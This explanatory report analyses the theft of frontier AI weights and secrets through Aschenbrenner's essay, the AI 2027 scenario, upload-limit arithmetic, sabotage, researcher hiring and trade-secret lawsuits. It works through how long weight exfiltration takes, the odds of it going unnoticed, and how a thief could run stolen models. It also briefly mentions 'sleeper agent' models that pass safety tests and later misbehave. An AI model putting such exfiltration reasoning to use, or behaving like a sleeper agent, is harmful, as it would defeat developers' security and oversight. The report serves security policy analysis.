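His reason was that companies were running short of new text to train on, and he expected that larger clusters of chips alone would soon stop producing better models. Further progress would depend on new methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and synthetic data, which models write for other models to learn from. Laboratories were inventing these methods in 2024, and a rival who stole them then could use them in every later training run.

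Weights would become worth stealing as models approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Aschenbrenner thought this could happen in three or four years. Strong protection for weights would also take years, because it would require new hardware and redesigned clusters. He therefore wanted laboratories to lock down their secrets and start work on weight security immediately, so that the protection would be ready when the weights mattered.

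He worried most about the theft of an automated researcher's weights just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and make each generation better at it. The country that stole them would have its own explosion and erase the American lead. Because a few months' advantage might decide military supremacy, both countries would be tempted to skip safety work. He added that thieves might not need to enter the cluster where the laboratory trained the model. They could instead target the clusters that run finished models, which would probably be larger, would host the automated researchers and might be less well guarded.

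But Aschenbrenner described the problem in 2024 as one of people. He wrote that thousands of employees had access to important secrets with almost no background checks, that researchers discussed their work at parties, and that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million. Friends had told him that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. So even the best-known advocate of guarding weights thought that the most valuable secrets at the time were in researchers' heads, and that a rival could get them by hiring.

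He still thought laboratories could keep secrets, because only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. But many trading firms bind departing staff with non-compete agreements, which laboratories in California can't enforce.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is also weaker than it looks. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite wrongly, and Aschenbrenner argues that this sent the German bomb project down a dead end. But by 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities explained Bothe's result. The German army decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much, so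 secrecy may have contributed to the decision but was not the only reason for it.

### Measuring secrets in chips

Aschenbrenner compared the theft of secrets to owning a cluster ten or more times larger. The comparison works because better methods multiply the value of whatever chips a laboratory has:

effective compute = chips × efficiency of the methods

He estimated that efficiency improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times. On that trend, two years of secrets give the same benefit as a cluster 10 times larger, and four years the same as one 100 times larger. He estimated that American export controls on chips raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, and complained that American laboratories were leaking secrets worth about as much.

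His rate is close to the one researchers at Epoch AI estimated in March 2024, with compute needs halving every eight months. At that rate, a lead of *m* months cuts compute needs by a factor of 2^(m/8), or 8 after two years and 64 after four.

The length of the lead is more doubtful. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets. After the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry in early 2025, The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited expert estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. With that lag, the formula implies that stealing the secrets would be equivalent to having a cluster 1.8 to 2.4 times larger. A gain of that size would still make a break-in well worthwhile, but it is far smaller than a factor of ten or a hundred.

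Even this may be too high, since Chinese laboratories probably lagged partly because they had fewer good chips. But the formula leaves out the secrets Aschenbrenner considered most important. If ordinary training really had stopped producing gains, no number of chips could make up for lacking the new method.

### Two objections and his replies

Some critics replied that strict security would slow American research too much. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger protection might slow innovation. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. A 10% slowdown hurts a single competing laboratory, but he argued that the country gains if every laboratory accepts it, because keeping 90% of the progress as a national advantage is better than losing the whole advantage to leaks. He also thought gradual tightening would be less disruptive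 than a sudden crackdown ordered by a frightened government.

Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that everything leaks without the new security measures and nothing leaks with them. Suppose instead that a rival would progress at 80% of the American pace unaided and that half of the extra American progress leaks. The American lead then grows by 10 points a year, half of the 20-point difference. If the measures slow American progress by 10%, the difference falls to 10 points, so they would have to stop every leak for the lead to grow as fast as before. If the rival's own pace were only 50%, the lead would grow faster with the measures once they cut leakage from half to less than about 37%. Security is therefore more worthwhile for a country far ahead than for one only slightly ahead, and Aschenbrenner believed America was far ahead. Nobody had measured the 10% slowdown either, and RAND's experts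 disagreed widely about what the strictest measures would cost. His point about timing still holds, because defences that take years to build cannot wait until everybody agrees they are necessary.

Other critics thought the United States would stay ahead anyway by moving faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner answered that China might build larger power plants and clusters and might be less cautious, so it could win with equal models. He added that the size of the lead matters even if America keeps it. A lead of a year or two would give a government time to pause and test a dangerous system, but a lead of one or two months would not.

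Aschenbrenner's argument about lead time is the better of his two replies, because it requires only that stolen models or methods shorten the lead, whoever wins in the end. His claim about Chinese construction depends on chips as well as electricity, and a thief with the weights of an automated researcher but few chips could run only a few copies. He also mentioned Russia, Iran and North Korea, which could misuse a single stolen model but would have even more trouble than China running thousands of copies.

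### The forecast and the public record

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No public evidence confirms that this happened or that anyone stole a leading laboratory's closed weights. He thought Ding's case was probably one of many, but Ding copied his files before the essay appeared, so the case doesn't show that the prediction came true.

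The absence of evidence means less here than it would for most crimes, because a researcher who describes a technique over dinner leaves no log entry and a government that detects a theft may not disclose it. Aschenbrenner's forecast is therefore almost impossible to disprove from public information, and later events are partly consistent with it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. This was the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to train it.

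The gap was four months. Aschenbrenner could take that as a sign that the secret had leaked. It also fits a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek's engineers knew from o1 that the approach worked and worked out how to do it themselves. In that case, tighter security at OpenAI would have delayed them very little.

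## 2025: What a thief would gain from a stolen automated researcher

Aschenbrenner most feared that a rival would steal an automated researcher just before AI systems began to improve themselves, but he did not describe in detail what the thief could do with it. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, was an attempt to do so. It is a month-by-month story of AI over the following few years, and a theft of model weights is one of its turning points. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it, drawing on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation. Vice President JD Vance later told an interviewer that he had read it.

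### The theft of Agent-2

The two main companies in AI 2027 are invented: OpenBrain is the leading American laboratory and DeepCent the leading Chinese one. Early in 2026 OpenBrain uses a model named Agent-1 in its own research and improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. AI 2027 calls this a research multiplier of 1.5, because a week's work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but covers only better methods, which AI 2027 estimates produce about half of AI progress, while more compute produces the rest. A year earlier, the worst loss OpenBrain could have suffered was a leaked algorithmic secret. Now a thief who took Agent-1 could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%.

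By the middle of 2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind. The government starts to pool the country's AI research and directs most new chips to a single site. Chinese spies already routinely collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The weights are harder to steal because they are a multi-terabyte file behind SL3 defences. The intelligence services think they could take them perhaps once before OpenBrain noticed and tightened its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for something better and risk being locked out.

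In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running. China waits until February to steal it. OpenBrain's monitoring software detects the unusual transfer, but China still gets the file, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation.

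By August in the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is using the stolen model and has trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but it is progressing at only half the speed. AI multiplies DeepCent's research speed by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25. The theft has helped DeepCent a good deal but has not put it ahead, and AI 2027 attributes most of the shortfall to chips.

### Size as protection

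After the theft OpenBrain trains Agent-3, whose weights take up about 10 terabytes. The time needed to send a file out of a data centre depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because a byte is eight bits.

| What the thief sends | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
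| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 kilobyte | under 0.001 seconds | under 0.001 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |

A longer transfer gives the security team more time to notice it. If the team has a 5% chance each day of spotting an unauthorised transfer, a thief has a 95% chance of finishing a 22-hour transfer unseen, a 62% chance of finishing a nine-day one, and a less than 1% chance of finishing a 93-day one.

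In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so a second theft like the first would take more than three months, at about 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The AI Futures Project thought this would slow OpenBrain's progress only a little. Closing every fast connection would slow it much more, because data centres that train a model together have to exchange its weights quickly. OpenBrain keeps those links open, watches them more closely and adds another layer of encryption. The project did not think this would necessarily stop a top-priority state operation, but assumed that American intelligence would at least have advance warning of one.

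The limits on outgoing traffic that Anthropic adopted under its ASL-3 standard rely on the same idea. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) described them as preliminary. Anthropic's systems can block outgoing traffic when the company detects a suspicious rise. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits had also required the company to find out which data normally left its systems and why.

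Upload limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and in the scenario some Chinese officials suggest infiltrating a data centre. The limits also protect small files less than large ones, and models may shrink. A thief might be able to halve the file by storing each weight with fewer digits. One commentator on a draft of the scenario later lost some confidence in upload limits because laboratories were moving towards smaller models that got more of their ability from reinforcement learning. If a thief could capture what reinforcement learning added without moving the whole model, the model's size would matter less.

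### Protection measured in months

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's security supplement, includes transfer time in its definition of security. RAND's levels describe which attackers a laboratory can probably stop. The supplement's weights security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) use the same five classes of attacker but add a time limit. For instance, a laboratory is at WSL4 if it has a 95% chance of withstanding a standard state operation that tries to steal its frontier weights in under two months.

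Under this definition, a laboratory's level can change when its model does. With a 10-terabyte model, the defender has to keep a thief below 5 terabytes a month, or about 15 megabits per second. Dean expected frontier models to reach that size in April 2027 and to shrink to 5 terabytes by December, as AI researchers made them more efficient. The defender would then have to halve the limit for the same protection. Some earlier entries in Dean's table don't fit the definition. For December 2025, Dean lists a 4-terabyte model and a critical rate of 1 terabyte a month, at which a theft would take four months rather than two.

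Dean gave algorithmic secrets a separate scale, a year before RAND published its own. The scale covers the 10 kilobytes of text that would be most useful to a rival out of everything a laboratory learned in the past month. The defence fails if more than 1 kilobyte of that text, about 170 English words, gets out. Dean estimated that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the figures Dean gives, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. Limits on outgoing data can't stop a leak that small, and it may not pass through a computer at all. Dean thought that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

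The defence against that kind of leak is to tell fewer people. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of people with access were compromised, roughly the rate among the most important 1,000 people in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one spy, and a group of 100 has a 39% chance. Ten security professionals polled in January 2025 put the chance at 51% for 200 top researchers in an American government project, even if the government had chosen them to avoid spies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can cut people off because its models do most of the work. Even so, one spy remains until August 2027 and tells Beijing about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

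In a small poll at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

### How many copies a thief could run

A thief who has the file can run as many copies as its chips allow:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

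A thief with 10,000 chips that each produce 100 tokens a second could run 20,000 copies of the model, if each copy writes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a second. At the price RAND gave in 2024, under half a cent per thousand tokens, running them all would cost at most $158 million a year, or about $8,000 per copy. A model good enough to do research might well cost more to run.

These inputs are only round numbers, but they can be checked against the scenario, in which OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The scenario puts human thought at 10 words a second, so a copy produces about 300 words, or 400 tokens, a second. It doesn't give OpenBrain's chip count at that point, but OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute. DeepCent's main site has the equivalent of two million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so OpenBrain has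 at least four million. Six per cent of that is 240,000 chips, or 1.2 for each copy. On these figures, 10,000 chips run about 8,300 copies, fewer than in the first example but eight times as fast.

The thief also needs chips for experiments. By June 2027 OpenBrain uses 25% of its compute for experiments and 6% for running the copies that design them. A thief who divided 10,000 chips between these two uses in the same proportion would have about 1,900 for running the model.

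| Assumptions | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second per chip, 50 per copy | 20,000 |
| Agent-3 at human speed | 250,000 |
| Agent-3 at 30 times human speed | 8,300 |
| Agent-3 at 30 times human speed, with chips set aside for experiments | 1,600 |
| The same, with a model ten times cheaper to run | 16,000 |

The assumed speed makes the largest difference, and the thief has some choice over it, since they can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. The estimated number of slow copies is probably too low, because chips work more efficiently when they answer many requests at once.

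The cheaper model stands for Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain makes from Agent-3. It is less capable than Agent-3 but a tenth of the price. A thief could make a similar model. The Cipher Brief described this as "take and transfer", where Chinese developers would steal an unreleased American model and distil its abilities into smaller ones, partly getting around American chip controls.

The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders running 30 times as fast, so it takes four copies to match one such coder, though a footnote puts the number at about eight. The 1,600 copies would therefore match 200 to 400 of these coders, which is still a very large staff by ordinary standards.

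A large coding staff is worth less than its size suggests. Even OpenBrain's 50,000 coders make its algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments still take time and each extra coder adds less than the last. Since algorithms account for about half of all progress, overall progress becomes about twice as fast. A thief with half as many copies would lose much less than half of the coding benefit, but would be badly held back by a shortage of chips for experiments.

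### What the file leaves out

Weights don't come with the software that runs them efficiently. A large model has to be spread over many chips, and a program must keep all of them busy while passing intermediate results between them. In AI 2027, DeepCent struggles with this because its chips are of mixed types and worse on average, and it needs more of them, which strains the network that connects them. Many can't use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so DeepCent's engineers have to write and maintain more complicated code. DeepCent gives this job to the stolen model, Agent-2, which within about a month has helped bring the company's use of its chips almost up to the American standard.

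If a stolen model is already nearly as good as the best engineers, the thief plausibly only has to get a few copies running, even badly, and those copies can then improve the system they run on. A model that needs close supervision would help much less, so the thief's own engineers would have to do more.

The thief would also lack OpenBrain's agent software, which groups several copies of Agent-3 into one coder, assigns them work and lets them test and submit code. The stolen model is very capable and could write a replacement, but the thief would have to find out by trial which arrangement works, and OpenBrain had years to do that.

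A thief would also lack the developer's researchers. The AI Futures Project forecasts that in June 2027, when Agent-3 writes all the code, OpenBrain's research would still slow by 50% if it lost all its human researchers, who contribute most by choosing what to work on. A thief without good researchers would get perhaps half of what OpenBrain gets from the model, and one with them could make up much of the difference. On this forecast, stealing the weights makes a few excellent researchers more valuable to a rival, at least until human researchers no longer add anything.

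Finally, the weights file doesn't contain the methods for training the next model. OpenBrain spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, and it trains Agent-2 on those recordings, on synthetic data and on a growing collection of games, coding challenges and research problems. A thief gets the resulting skills but not the data or the training code. DeepCent can use Agent-2 for research and train it further, but to match Agent-3 it has to invent or steal the new methods and pay for its own training run. AI 2027 expects China to train its own models once the last spy is caught.

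### How the forecast has held up

The real calendar has reached December 2026, when the story's Agent-2 is still in training. The writers have said that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were later. They have since graded their own predictions several times.

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Median date for a superhuman coder moved back by a year and a half |
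| February 2026 | Real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Real progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |

The February grading is from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April change is from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). An automated coder here means an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would arrive in mid-2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a plan for governments that assumes superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if no decisive action were taken.

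The predictions about China did worse. Critics had said in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues agreed that the predicted consolidation of Chinese laboratories had not happened. They still thought 12% was a reasonable guess at China's share of the world's compute. Their estimate that Chinese models were six months behind also looked about right. One composite of many benchmarks put the gap at about four months, but they suspected it was longer because no Chinese model seemed to match an Anthropic model that was already about four months old.

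Lifland and Kokotajlo also doubted that the leading American companies had reached SL3, the security level OpenBrain has when China starts planning its theft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against AI agents, though their weights might be better protected than the rest. They had expected OpenBrain to be three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but found that the real leaders were within about two months of each other. They also guessed that by early 2026 no company had done a much larger training run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That doesn't show how large the weight files are, but if they are growing more slowly than Dean expected, their size protects them less from theft.

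The theft remains a forecast. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes one that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model.

### When to steal, and how often

A spy service that expects only one chance to steal the weights has an incentive to wait, and Dean's estimates of the research multipliers show how strong it is. For December 2025, Dean put OpenBrain's multiplier at 1.3 and DeepCent's at 1.15. If DeepCent had stolen OpenBrain's model then and benefited from it as much as OpenBrain did, each month of research would have yielded an extra 0.15 months of progress. Fourteen months later, the stolen Agent-2 could offer a multiplier of 3 to a company that had reached only about 1.5 by itself. That is an extra 1.5 months of progress per month, ten times the earlier gain.

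Waiting was therefore right unless the chance of success fell more than tenfold, say from 80% to below 8%. Dean expected security for OpenBrain's weights to rise from WSL2 to WSL3 in that time, which a capable state could still beat. After the theft, security rises to WSL4 and then WSL5, and the opportunity is gone. In general, waiting is right as long as the model's value grows faster than the chance of stealing it falls.

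In practice, a spy service knows neither rate well. To judge a model the public has never seen, it needs people inside the laboratory, and they may leave or be caught while it waits. The Cipher Brief's article on unreleased models warned that the United States could have a related problem if Chinese hackers came to know more about American companies' internal models than American officials did.

One reader of AI 2027 thought it naive to assume that China could steal the weights only once or twice. A team member replied that whether to include a second theft had been close to a toss-up. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower, and China had less to gain because by then it was only two or three months behind. A second theft would have been a big part of the story, since OpenBrain develops only three main models before December 2027.

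The reply is better than it may look, because the time a theft takes has to be set against the thief's lag. Stealing a model helps only if

time to copy it + time to get it running < time to build its equal

Before February 2027, DeepCent is six months behind. With a fast connection and a month to set up the stolen model, it gains about five months. Once it is only two or three months behind and the transfer takes three months, it would be better off training its own model. Upload limits can therefore make a theft pointless even when nobody detects it.

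The same calculation applies to the real world. If Chinese laboratories are four months behind, stealing a model that takes a day to copy and a month to set up gains them about three months. If copying takes 93 days instead of one, they gain nothing. They are presumably further behind unreleased models, which gives them a reason to steal those instead.

The close race between American companies weakens the argument that a state gets only one chance. In AI 2027, the leader is far enough ahead that China has one obvious target. If three companies are nearly level, a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences and, if caught, try another. If each company had an independent 30% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 66%.

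A spy service doesn't need to wait in the same way to take algorithmic secrets, because taking one seldom alerts the owner. So it makes sense for the service to do what China does in the scenario, collecting secrets all the time by spying or hiring and saving its one large operation for a model that can do a good deal of research by itself.

### When sabotage pays better

A rival can also close a gap by slowing the leader. Dean measured sabotage by the share of the other side's research multiplier that it prevents.

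| | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States slows China by | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| China slows the United States by | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The gap between the two rows is due to AI. Both sides use their own models to attack and to defend, and the American models are better at it. Ten people polled in January 2025 thought that to gain an extra month's lead within three months, the United States would need models that could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's models could.

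In early 2027 of the story, theft is a much better choice for China than sabotage. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 in December 2026 to 4 in April 2027, when OpenBrain's is 5. Even if half of that rise would have happened without the stolen model, sabotage would have to slow OpenBrain by 25% to narrow the gap as much, and Dean thought China could slow it by 2%. By August, a second theft would come too late to be useful, and sabotage becomes more attractive even though it does little. Some Chinese officials want to go further by acting against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

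The leader has little to gain from stealing a weaker model, so the American President answers the theft with cyberattacks. These do no serious damage at first, because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to one site and cut it off from outside networks. A country with too few chips to make much use of a stolen model is also likely to prefer sabotage.

Sabotage has drawbacks that theft doesn't. It gives the attacker no new abilities, helps the victim's other competitors, and invites retaliation. Dean expected both sides to keep it secret at first, because a hidden bug can hold up research for weeks. The Cipher Brief warned that China could use methods such as "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and later misbehave, against AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defence. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the United States depends on Chinese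 manufacturers for key data centre components, which exposes its AI supply chain to espionage and to attacks that would shut it down.

A 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Each state would know that its rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened their security, so none would try to race ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thought the idea would be "highly not crazy" if its assumptions were true, but that it relied on several. One must be that states can tell how far their rivals have got. In the AI 2027 scenario, that knowledge comes mainly from spies, and China loses its last spy in August 2027, just before OpenBrain builds a model better at AI research than any human.

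## 2025 and 2026: Pay for researchers rises and states restrict their movement

Companies have so far become more interested in hiring researchers, although they would be expected to lose interest if research ability were moving from people into files. Since the summer of 2025, American companies have offered individual researchers record pay, and China has begun to restrict where some of its own researchers may travel.

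A hiring race between American companies tests only part of the argument for stealing weights instead of hiring researchers. Meta would hire people even if a rival's weights were worth more, because taking the weights would be a crime. The race is a better test of the premise that models hold a large share of a laboratory's research ability. Any company can pay to use its rivals' public models, and if those models could replace a top researcher, nobody would pay one tens of millions of dollars a year. The test is imperfect because laboratories often have stronger models that they haven't released.

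### Meta's offers and the moves that followed

In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, it offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere as much as $300 million over four years. Some packages included far more money up front than those at other companies, which usually offered stock options that vest slowly. Meta also compensated recruits for shares they gave up by leaving. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited candidates at home and sometimes brought homemade soup.

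His recruits included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that reportedly included $1.5 billion in bonuses, then joined Meta a few months later. The highest pay in the field had reached about $500,000 a year by 2017. Meta's top offer was 150 times that, at $75 million a year, though only a few people can have received close to that amount.

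Rivals responded with similar tactics. OpenAI let new employees' stock options vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Microsoft hired more than 20 people from Google, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hired more than a dozen from Meta.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's recruits quickly left, some for OpenAI. In mid-2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, to Anthropic. Frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. They also reduce what a hire is worth, since the older patent studies found that much of a recruit's knowledge stayed with the recruit. A company that steals a model's weights does not face this risk.

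Lilian Weng joined OpenAI around 2018, rose to vice president of research and safety, and left in 2024. She later co-founded Thinking Machines. In a letter to colleagues published on 27 July 2026, she said the pressure of running a start-up had damaged her health. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, reported that she soon returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that she would lead a team supporting this and other research. Her departure left Thinking Machines with two of its six co-founders, and 13 of its 42 founding staff had gone.

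OpenAI had therefore hired an experienced person to help automate the work of people like her. The hire is hard to reconcile with the idea that models already hold most of the research ability, though it is consistent with them doing so soon.

### What a recruit may lawfully bring

Researchers who change jobs keep what they know, but they are not allowed to take copies of their old employer's code or weights. A technique they have memorised can also be a trade secret, but the old employer has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

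xAI tried to hold OpenAI responsible for what its recruits had taken. In August 2025 it sued one of its researchers, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and alleged that he had uploaded the source code of its Grok chatbot to a personal account. It sued OpenAI the following month. Eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI alleged that another of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had also copied source code. It added that Li and Fraiture had both exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter.

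Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes her as writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees and allowed it to amend its complaint. The amended complaint relied partly on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

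On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time without allowing another attempt. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin explains that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". An interviewer may ask what a candidate worked on, and the answer may be useful even if it contains no secrets.

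California law made xAI's task harder. Courts in many other places accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that an employee who takes a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject it because it would work like a non-compete agreement. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler, adds that merely possessing a secret doesn't count as misappropriation in California. xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. A court order stopped Li from starting work at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer, so xAI could not argue that he had used its code there. Li faced a more serious threat from a federal criminal investigation. By his account, the FBI searched his home the day before xAI sued him.

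If the suit had gone ahead, xAI would have needed evidence that OpenAI used the stolen material. Tishler compares this with a 2019 case involving the self-driving car company WeRide. A former WeRide executive founded a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide to join it. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed these abilities so quickly, and the court accepted this as evidence of theft. The same inference is weaker in AI, because companies release models with new abilities all the time and even their developers can't fully explain how the models work. A stolen training technique may leave no visible trace in the product.

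Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, may be stronger on the point where xAI failed, because it alleges conduct by OpenAI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple accuses two former employees of systematically stealing information about unreleased hardware, and OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if it is using documents they took. The case concerns devices rather than models, so it matters here mainly for the law on recruiting.

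An American company can hire a rival's researchers for their general know-how at fairly low legal risk, but the risk is serious if they bring the rival's files. A foreign company out of reach of American courts faces less of that risk, though the researcher it hires may not be any safer.

### Researchers who went to China

Several senior researchers have moved from American laboratories to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, went to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. The Financial Times, citing three headhunters, reported in April 2026 that more than 30 researchers had relocated in a year.

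Headhunters know only about the moves they arrange or hear of. They may miss people who return without a recruiter, count the same person twice, or exaggerate how busy the market is. Even if the true number were 60, it would be small compared with the staff of a single large laboratory. But the count doesn't measure what each person knew, and one person who had led a training run could matter more than 30 who had not.

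A study of DeepSeek's staff provides a firmer count. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, of the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, listed the authors named on the company's main papers and traced the institutions each had been affiliated with. Their first analysis, in April 2025, covered 223 authors of five papers. The June 2026 update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, added papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4. It covered 356 authors and found affiliations for 271 of them.

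| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with known affiliations | 271 | 100% |
| Only ever affiliated with Chinese institutions | 145 | 53.5% |
| Affiliated somewhere outside China | 126 | 46.5% |
| Affiliated with an American institution | 80 | 29.5% |

The share with purely Chinese careers would rise to 65% if none of the 85 missing authors had ever worked or studied abroad, and fall to 41% if all of them had. The reported share is probably close to the true one, but "over half" is certain only for the people Johnston and Zegart could trace.

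They also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved internationally ended up in China. This doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers return from America, because the sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's models, and those who emigrated and stayed away would rarely appear on its papers. For the same reason, the finding that people who stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to return applies only to this group, only 13 of whom had spent five or more years there.

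Citations are a rough measure of how accomplished the authors are. The 80 with American affiliations averaged 4,108 citations each, while the median for the whole pool was 681. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the gap, because a few highly cited people can raise a mean. The pool's median had been 249 a year earlier, and Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to other researchers citing DeepSeek's 2025 papers.

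### How much of DeepSeek's work mobility explains

Experience abroad may have contributed more to DeepSeek's core team than to its other researchers. Thirty-one people are authors of all seven papers, and only ten of them have spent their whole careers in China. Up to 21 of them, about two-thirds, have spent time abroad, though some of the 21 may have unknown histories. If this core team makes the main design decisions, foreign training could matter a good deal to DeepSeek even though most of its authors never had any.

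However, an American affiliation may reflect a doctorate finished years ago, which would give a researcher skill and knowledge of published methods but not a competitor's secrets. Only someone who recently worked on a frontier model could bring its developer's unpublished methods. So far fewer than the 80 authors with known American affiliations may have been able to carry secrets directly from the United States, though some of the 85 untraced authors may have worked there too.

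Returnees can also teach colleagues who never left. The author list doesn't capture this, or what DeepSeek learned from published research, other developers' open-weight models and the outputs of closed models. Mobility probably explains some of DeepSeek's expertise but little of its knowledge of American secrets. The Hoover figures can't settle the point about secrets, because they show where people have been and not what they knew.

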